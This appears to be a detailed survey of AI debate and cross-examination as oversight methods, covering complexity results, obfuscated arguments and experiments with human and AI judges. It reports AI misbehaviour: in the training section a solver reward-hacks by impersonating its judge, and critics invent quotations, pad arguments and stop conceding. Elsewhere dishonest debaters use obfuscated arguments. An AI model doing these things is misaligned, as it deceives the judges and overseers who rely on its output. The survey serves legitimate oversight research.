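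Irving and colleagues also claimed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with ordinary computing power can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A judge who reads a single argument can manage only NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check in full. In the board game, a written proof that the first player can force a win would have to include a reply to every possible move. Two debaters can instead play one game, each choosing their best moves, and the judge only has to see who won. The prime-counting debate described earlier works the same way, because the opponent chooses which half of the count to examine.

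Debate and questioning a single prover therefore reach the same class of problems, though debate uses a perfect opponent and questioning uses random choices. Babai and colleagues mention that NEXP similarly corresponds to a game with three players, in which two are on the same side but can't communicate, and their opponent can talk to both. A debate could reach NEXP if a debater had to answer alongside a partner they couldn't communicate with.

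### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues tested debate by having people argue about physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers introduced a fixed structure in which the debaters divide an argument into claims and then examine one of them. This exposed another problem, because a debater could make an ambiguous claim and decide later what it meant.

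Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She divides her claim into two parts, three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first part, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Both lists look correct, but she has counted 5 twice. Since the debate follows only one part, she never has to defend both lists.

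Barnes and Christiano's solution is *cross-examination*. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of her as she was at that moment. Bob can later ask the copy what "between 5 and 10" means, and it answers without knowing which part he will challenge. If the copy excludes 5 from the second range, Bob challenges the count for that range, where Alice has only 7 left to list. If the copy includes 5 in both ranges, he challenges the step that adds the two counts, which counts 5 twice. If Alice then gives a different definition from her copy, Bob shows the judge both answers.

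Bob could expose this trick in a sentence, but ambiguity in the physics debates was harder to explain. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when floating ice containing a large air bubble melts. "The iceberg's displacement" might mean the water displaced by the ice and air together or by the ice alone. A dishonest debater could use one meaning to show that the displacement increases and the other to show that water spills over. Explaining the difference takes up space in a debate that has to be short enough for the judge to follow.

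The copy has the same role as the second prover, who hears about a switch without knowing the clause. With perfect debaters, adding the copy raises the limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In practice, it keeps Alice from evading an attack she sees coming by changing a definition, a number or an earlier assumption. Her copy can still answer vaguely, but Bob can quote the vague answer if Alice later relies on something more precise.

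Cross-examination can also produce false alarms. An honest debater and her copy may answer an obscure question differently, as honest witnesses do, so the judge has to decide whether a difference matters. The researchers also worried about how AI systems would behave in training. A dishonest debater does best if her copies agree with one another but Bob can't predict their answers, and the researchers suspected that such a game has no equilibrium.

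### Errors that neither debater can find

Even after Alice has committed herself, Bob still has to find her mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes that nobody is known to have found. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without finding them. Alice says it has none. She takes the range where the smaller factor would have to be, divides it in two and says neither half contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about one of them, but he can't tell which. If he keeps guessing a half and she keeps dividing it, the chance that the factor is still in the range he has chosen after 30 divisions is about one in a billion.

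Questioning Alice's copies doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is and they all say that neither half contains one. Random checks worked in the clause–variable test, but they are unlikely to find the flaw here because only one of an enormous number of small ranges contains the factor. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw in it if there were one. An argument might meet this condition because it is short, or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

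They don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that it is much easier to prove that factors exist than to find them. But they believe they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had studied. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many steps, she either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

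The judge can't reject an argument just because the other side says it must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say this about a long, correct argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If mistakes in different steps are unrelated, he should be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano say that if the honest debater has only ordinary computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are the claims that one prover could establish with a written proof of reasonable length, without any debate.

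*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing what Bob has to do. Suppose Alice divides the range into ten parts and says that none contains a factor. Bob now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to choose a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If neither of them knows where the factor is, Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true, while being certain that one of the ten is false. Alice will probably choose a true claim, so his estimate will be wrong by ten percentage points. If she divides that part into ten again, his next error will probably be only one point. Her reward is proportional to the errors she identifies, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

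An honest Alice can win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about every study creates at most a 4% doubt about the majority. For a conclusion that depends on ten claims all being true, ρ is 10.

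The procedure sets a limit on ρ in advance, and an argument that exceeds it will tend to lose even if it is correct. This is the safer way to fail, because an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, whether or not they are stable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of parts in each step, so the steps have to be small. The average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks with every level of argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it is only 1/4096 of the most she could win. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the present authors found and corrected the mistake. The theorem doesn't show how often people can put the arguments they care about into a stable form.

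### Cross-examining language models

Researchers have also tried using cross-examination without a debate to find a language model's mistakes. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model make a factual claim and another question the first model about it. Often both were the same model with different instructions. When a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, the examiner asked who the god of marriage was and whether Hera had any connection with marriage. This time the model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

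The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before giving its verdict. In the most accurate version, Cohen and colleagues ran three examinations of each claim and took the majority verdict. The table shows how many false claims this caught when ChatGPT played both roles, compared with simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure:

| Set of questions | False claims caught by asking "are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Share of cross-examination's rejections that were right |
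|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 82% |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 87% |

ChatGPT got about 54% of the PopQA questions wrong. At these rates, out of 1,000 claims cross-examination would catch about 457 of the 544 false ones and wrongly reject about 68 true ones.

Cohen and colleagues attribute part of this success to the follow-up questions, but in their results with GPT-3, most of the gain seems to have come from holding several different examinations. On Natural Questions, a combined measure of false claims caught and correct rejections was 78.0 with three examinations, 68.5 with a single examination that included follow-up questions, and 68.3 without follow-up questions.

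The method worked less well when a model's mistakes supported one another. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had also given a wrong answer to at least one of the examiner's questions. One model said that an octahedron has eight corners, then explained that three edges meet at each. These answers were consistent with each other because they describe a cube. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

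These models were mostly making mistakes rather than lying, and the one being examined could see the earlier questions and answers. Its situation therefore differed from that of a debater whose separated copy has to defend a planned lie. Cohen and colleagues also tested false claims that the models had invented on request, and the three-examination version rejected between 76% and 99% of them. But every claim in that test was false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

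Later work has looked at how to ask better questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer is consistent with its answers to follow-up questions. Suppose one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers, and a model answers that the second guest is the one who is "giving". A useful follow-up question is whether handing out flyers counts as giving, because a "no" would contradict the model's first answer.

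Their program breaks the question and explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. It then looks for statements that might conflict with the model's answer and has a language model turn them into yes/no questions. At least two of three human raters gave the top score to 45.0% of its questions, compared with 38.3% for a language model that wrote questions without this preparation.

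The program's advantage is less clear in absolute numbers, because it produced fewer good questions as well as far fewer poor ones. Both methods started from the same 20 explanations, all written by one model. The program's 40 attempts produced 18 top-rated questions, 10 poorer ones and 12 failures. The language model's 60 attempts produced 23 top-rated questions, 33 poorer ones and 4 failures. A computer can detect and discard the failures. Villa and colleagues rated only the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many contradictions those questions would expose. They also warn that a model can explain itself consistently without revealing what led to its answer.

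## AI debate experiments with judges who lack the evidence

The theorems about debate assume that debaters can always find each other's mistakes. Real debaters sometimes miss them, so researchers have also measured how often judges pick the right answer after a debate, after a consultancy and with no help.

### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues used human debaters in their experiment with unread stories, where debate beat consultancy by ten points. They found no benefit when they used GPT-4 as the debater instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit in a large experiment with AI debaters, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

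The experiments used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, while the judge saw only their arguments. A debate in which the debaters can read a source that the judge can't is called a *hidden-evidence debate*. In the consultancies, a single copy defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate and consultancy transcripts both had a 900-word limit.

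| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study of similar questions. People who read a short debate did almost as well as people who had read the story. The main test used only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy in every smaller trial that included both. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and that 94% of those were right.

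More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters of varying skill, made from four language models. For each argument, a model could write several versions, and a second model picked the one it rated most convincing. The debaters that won more often led the judge to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness mostly helped those defending wrong answers.

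As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, these judges saw a quotation labelled as verified if a program found that it matched the story word for word. They were told to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running three versions of the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both argue and quote, and least accurate when they could only argue. The same was true of consultancy. Free argument seems to have helped whichever side was wrong, but the researchers kept it in the main experiment because it is more natural for human readers. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

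Khan and colleagues also read every transcript that had led a person to the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't managed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a passage from the story that would have settled the question.

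The results may overstate how well debate would work against a determined liar. The models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the right answer to the judge regardless of the evidence. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by rewording the instructions and choosing the most plausible wrong answer to each question. They still say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, because developers had trained these models partly to be honest.

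They also limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without verification, they warn, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell.

### When the judge sees the same material

In earlier experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions from the same collection for one or two rounds, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. The short length of the debates probably isn't the only reason, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found no significant difference between one-round and three-round debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

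Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used nine sets of questions. For three of these, the debaters could read an article and show the judge verified passages from it. For the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters had no extra information. Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

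Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, including those with nothing hidden. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, since a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than alone, though all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves.

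When nothing was hidden from the judge, most of this gain disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse with debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the questions with articles, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after a consultancy than after a debate. On the other questions, debate did no better than consultancy. But judges in these consultancies were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates they caught many more wrong choices but also rejected more right ones. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is likely to be wrong, and part of its lead in the standard comparison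 comes from making the consultant defend so many wrong answers.

### A critic that is better than the judge

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend an answer it disagrees with. The judge sees the problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

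Their measure of success is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The score for correct solutions combines the share of them that the judge recognises with the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right. The score for incorrect solutions works the same way. A judge can't get a high macro-F1 by approving everything, even if most of the solutions are correct.

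Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' reasoning. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
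| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. The judges in those two pairings also did less checking after hearing from the critic, and tended to treat its objection as evidence in itself.

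In every pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. Elasky and colleagues did rule out a more obvious explanation, that debate succeeded where the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. The model was better at checking in every pairing, including where debate made no difference.

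Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about the same share of correct solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, judges still did worse with two independent consultants than with a debate, so the benefit there didn't come only from hearing two speakers.

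### Judges who rely on what they already know

Unlike the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, people judging a factual dispute usually can't work through the whole problem themselves, and they may also start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Copies of GPT-4o argued each side, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judges could question them.

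Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly after consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final advantage for debate was about 15 points among people with mainstream views, but less than 5 points and not statistically significant among sceptics. AI judges were about as accurate as people after debates, at 69.8%, and reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them personas that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs.

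The consultancy results show that a single adviser can easily mislead people. Judges gave up a correct answer 51% of the time when a consultant argued against it, and a wrong answer 75% of the time. They could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to benefit from a consultant that was wrong half the time.

Carro and colleagues tested people on less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each question had two statements, one true and one false, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them over three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy and chose a statement before and after it.

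In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who had a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The debate group started at 41.3%, worse than tossing a coin, so its members could have improved just by guessing again. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing the question with others. They gained less, with increases of 11 points among 127 people and 4 points among 105. Accuracy across all 324 people in the three groups rose from 48% to 59%.

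Comparing how often people changed right and wrong answers is more informative. After reading a debate, people in these three groups changed 35% of their wrong answers but only 16% of their right ones. After a consultancy, they changed 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones. Debate therefore helped people decide when to change their minds, while consultancy did not.

These judges could only compare the debaters' claims with what they already knew and look for weaknesses in the arguments. They were not allowed to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other source, and the debates had no quotation checker. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, for example, one debater cited Concorde's entry into service in 1976, while the other said research had shown that commercial supersonic flight was not viable. A judge who remembered Concorde could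 see a problem with the second claim, but one who had never heard of it could not look it up.

This is close to the situation Khan and colleagues warned about, in which a debater can invent evidence. The judges' accuracy still improved, so debate can help even without verified quotations. Their accuracy remained far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison. The improvement can't have come from debaters conceding, because their instructions forbade it.

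Combining judgements helped too. Carro and colleagues took the majority vote in groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the question with other people after the debate did not help further.

Most AI judges gained little. When they answered without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates and from 84% to 77% after consultancies. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate added little because much of the relevant information was already in these models' training data.

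They also instructed the models to start with a true or false belief about the general topic, so that about half of their initial answers would be wrong. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but the other judges did not improve significantly. Some became more attached to the belief they had started with. For example, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 copies with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%.

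### Training models through debate

The debaters in these experiments were already-trained models instructed to debate. Training them to win debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, could change how they behave. Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate on questions about stories the judges could not read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked whether debate could also stop a model from learning to fool its judge.

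Researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic. They used the correct answers to measure the results, but not in either kind of training.

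Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It began adding comments to its solutions impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained something like this. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

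Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than this two-point gain because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the critic a reason to fool the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every game because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

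Training also made the critic concede less often. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but late in training it rarely conceded because winning earned more reward. A judge therefore can't count on trained debaters to admit when they are wrong, although Khan and colleagues' untrained debaters often did.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked them against the solution but often believed the critic anyway. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but the critics in that experiment had not been trained to win.

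### What each judge could check

The table gives the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, except where noted. The tasks and judges vary so much that a larger gain in one row doesn't show that its kind of checking works better.

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could check | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 10 points |
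| Khan and colleagues | People | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 22 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Four AI models | Verified quotations from a hidden article, or the whole question | Debate ahead in both cases, but not when the consultant chose its answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five AI models | The whole problem and the proposed solution | 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, about zero in two |
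| Rahman and colleagues | People | Arguments with cited sources, against their own knowledge | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Arguments, against their own knowledge | 9 points in the main group, which started 10 points lower |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Arguments, against information from its training | 2 to 3 points, not significant |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The whole problem and the proposed solution | 2 points in the solver's peak accuracy, compared with training without a critic |

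## Whether agreement patterns explain what judges gain from debate

Organisers usually assign the debaters opposite answers, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that they disagree. Only finer patterns can help, such as which supporting claims an opponent leaves undisputed, which points she concedes and which questions she avoids.

### What an undisputed claim is worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the judge could learn this way. Alice makes a claim about a story that Bob has read but the judge hasn't, and Bob decides whether to dispute it. Suppose he disputes 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones. He then leaves 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones undisputed, so his silence favours the claim by 7 to 1. An objection counts against it by 3 to 1. A judge who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would raise this to about 88% if Bob said nothing and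 lower it to 25% if he objected.

To work out which answer is right, the judge can compare how often each debater's claims are disputed. Suppose the debater with the right answer says only true things, each claim by the other has a 40% chance of being false, and both dispute claims at the rates above. The debater with the right answer will then face objections to 30% of her claims, and the other to 54% of his. If each makes ten claims, and Bob disputes three of Alice's while she disputes five of his, the odds are 7.5 to 1 that Alice has the right answer. But a debater with the wrong answer could avoid the extra objections by choosing true claims that happen to favour it. Both sides would then face objections at the same rate, and the judge would learn nothing from counting them.

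A bigger problem arises if Bob can object without penalty. Once he notices that the judge believes disputed claims less, he does best to dispute everything Alice says. He then objects to true and false claims equally often, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is 1.

A penalty for failed objections would give Bob a reason to be selective. Suppose he gains one point for an objection that the judge doesn't check and loses nine for one that fails a check. If the judge checks a share *q* of objections, disputing a claim that Bob knows to be true earns him (1 − *q*) − 9*q* on average, which is negative once *q* is above 10%. The judge therefore needs some access to the story to learn much from the pattern of disputes. Limiting Bob to a few objections isn't enough by itself, because without checks he would use them on the claims that hurt him most, whether or not those claims were false.

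### How long a claim has gone unchallenged

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020), abramdemski considered the school debating rule that a claim stands unless the opponent refutes it, but rejected the rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that judges do favour the last speaker. When AI debaters took turns, the AI judge significantly favoured the one who went second.

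In a reply to the post, Christiano said that what a judge can infer from silence depends on how much time is left. If nobody challenges a claim when several rounds remain, the judge can infer that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging it in those rounds. The judge can infer nothing from silence once time has run out. One suggestion in the discussion was to end debates at random, so that debaters never know which claims their opponents will have no time to answer.

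The discussion also covered debates in which both sides choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested resampling the answers until they differed. abramdemski objected that debaters would then learn nothing from questions they agreed on, and that "agreement isn't a great signal" of a good answer. The two debaters are usually the same neural network, so they may agree long before their answers are good. This is close to the case where Bob merely copies Alice. Shah thought developers could reward varied answers early in training and phase the reward out later. Vanessa Kosoy preferred yes/no questions with assigned sides, which avoid the problem but make the disagreement uninformative.

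### What a reply reveals

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out how much a listener can infer from a debater's choice of reply. Their model has five equally important facts. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday saying which of two television channels was better that day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports. The listener hasn't, and he wants to pick the channel that was better on most days. Each debater can show him one report that favours their own channel, and neither can fake one.

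If the listener took the two reports at face value, he would usually have one for each channel and could only toss a coin. There are 32 equally likely combinations of reports, and he would be wrong in 15 of them on average. He can do much better by announcing a rule about which replies will persuade him. Applied to this example, one of the best rules is:

| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he shows |
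|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

This rule leads to the wrong channel in only 3 of the 32 cases, and no rule for this kind of debate does better. It works because the listener uses Bob's reply to infer what is in the reports he didn't show. If Alice shows Monday and Bob shows Wednesday, the listener infers that Tuesday went to channel A, since Bob would have won by showing it. The chance that A is better overall is then 75%. If Bob shows Thursday or Friday, both Tuesday and Wednesday must have gone to A, so A is certainly better. If he shows Tuesday, the chance that A is better falls to 20%.

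People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer a report about Tuesday, and 69% thought a report about Wednesday would be more persuasive than one about Thursday, although the evidence in both was equally good.

If Alice alone shows two reports, the best rule leads to 4 mistakes in 32. Letting Bob choose the second report prevents only one of these. If Alice and Bob choose at the same time, the best rule leads to 5 mistakes. A rule must also be simple enough for people to use. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, consider a rule that requires Bob to reply about a neighbouring item, here the day before or after Alice's. That rule also leads to 5 mistakes. A simple debate can therefore do worse than a single speaker who shows the same amount of evidence under a well-chosen rule.

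The results are much better if Alice can make claims without proving them. In another procedure that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, she names three days on which she says A was better, and Bob wins if he can show a report that proves her wrong about one of them. She can safely name three days only if A was better on most of all the days, so the listener never makes a mistake, although he sees at most one report. If Bob shows no report, the listener can conclude that all three claims are true, but only because Bob has read every report, wants to win and must prove his objections. If the listener accepted unproven objections, Bob would object even when Alice's claims were true.

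Concessions can be just as useful. Suppose neither debater can lie, but Alice may admit that a day went to B. Under one rule, if she concedes Thursday, Bob must show Monday, Wednesday or Friday to win. If those three days went to A, he can't, so Alice wins by conceding. With a matching rule for days that she claims, this procedure also never leads to a mistake.

### Rewarding the side with more to say

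In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), the judge can learn who is right even though the debaters never respond to each other. Suppose a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. If she asks an economist on each side for four examples and checks that all eight are genuine, she learns nothing from their success, because both sides can find four.

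But the economist with 32 examples has more to choose from. The politician can exploit this by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. If she ranked all 40 examples at random and asked each economist for their highest-ranked one, the economist with more examples would win 80% of the time. Ranking sets of four works much better, because 32 examples make 35,960 such sets and 8 make only 70. The economist with more examples would then have the top-ranked set about 99.8% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a more elaborate rule gets at least 99.99% right if each economist knows which examples the other has.

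This rule would be impractical because the 200 historical periods in the full example contain about 65 million possible sets of four. It also works only if the politician can verify examples. If the economists could invent them, each would always have one that met her preference. The method explains precisely why wrong answers can be harder to defend, but it doesn't use agreement.

### What a judge loses by keeping only the consensus

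Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that a judge who relies only on what both debaters accept can lose information about the truth. A judge who reasons perfectly can't do better with a summary of the agreed points than with the whole transcript, because the summary is only part of the debate. He does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed his decision. In the model with invented numbers, Bob's objection to a claim by Alice counts 3 to 1 against it. A judge who sees only the agreed points doesn't learn that Alice made the claim, so he can't count the objection against her side.

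A real judge may reason badly, and so may do better without misleading arguments. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which pairs of models looked for errors in GPT-4's answers. In one version the models argued for opposite verdicts, in another they tried to reach a consensus, and in a third they tried to help the judge by adding missing evidence and accepting each other's good points. The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs for GPT-4o-mini paired with each of two partners, with GPT-4o-mini also acting as the judge. F2 gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms.

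| Partner | GPT-4o-mini alone | Opposite verdicts | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (77.3 alone) | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral Small (62.4 alone) | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Consensus helped a little when the models were about equally good, but GPT-4o-mini did worse with a much weaker partner than it did alone. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model would give up a correct judgement to reach agreement. When the models' first answers differed, the final consensus depended little on which of them was right, even though a judge had the most to gain in these cases. Across all the pairs they tested, a judge who always sided with the right model would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

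Having debaters argue for opposite verdicts gave the worst results, and these debaters often invented evidence or sounded far too confident. Chen and colleagues prove that if debaters care only about winning and can send any message without penalty, there is always an uninformative equilibrium, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that judges learn anything. They accept that other experiments have had more informative outcomes. Skipping the debate whenever the two models' first answers matched improved the competitive version, though the collaborative version still did better. Disagreement that models reach on their own can be informative in a way that assigned disagreement can't.

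### Four explanations for the gain

There are at least four reasons why a debate might help a judge. He may check part of the evidence for himself, he may learn from the pattern of disputes, wrong answers may be harder to defend, or a critic may simply know more than he does. They predict different results when the organisers change the debate:

| Explanation | Without verified quotations | When debaters dispute everything | When the judge sees only verdicts |
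|---|---|---|---|
| The judge checks part of the evidence | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains | No gain |
| The judge learns from the pattern of disputes | The gain remains if debaters still dispute selectively | The gain disappears | No gain from assigned verdicts |
| Wrong answers are harder to defend | The gain shrinks if quotations made them harder to defend | The gain remains | No gain |
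| The critic knows more | The gain remains | The gain remains only if the judge can use the content of the objections | The gain remains if the critic chooses its verdict |

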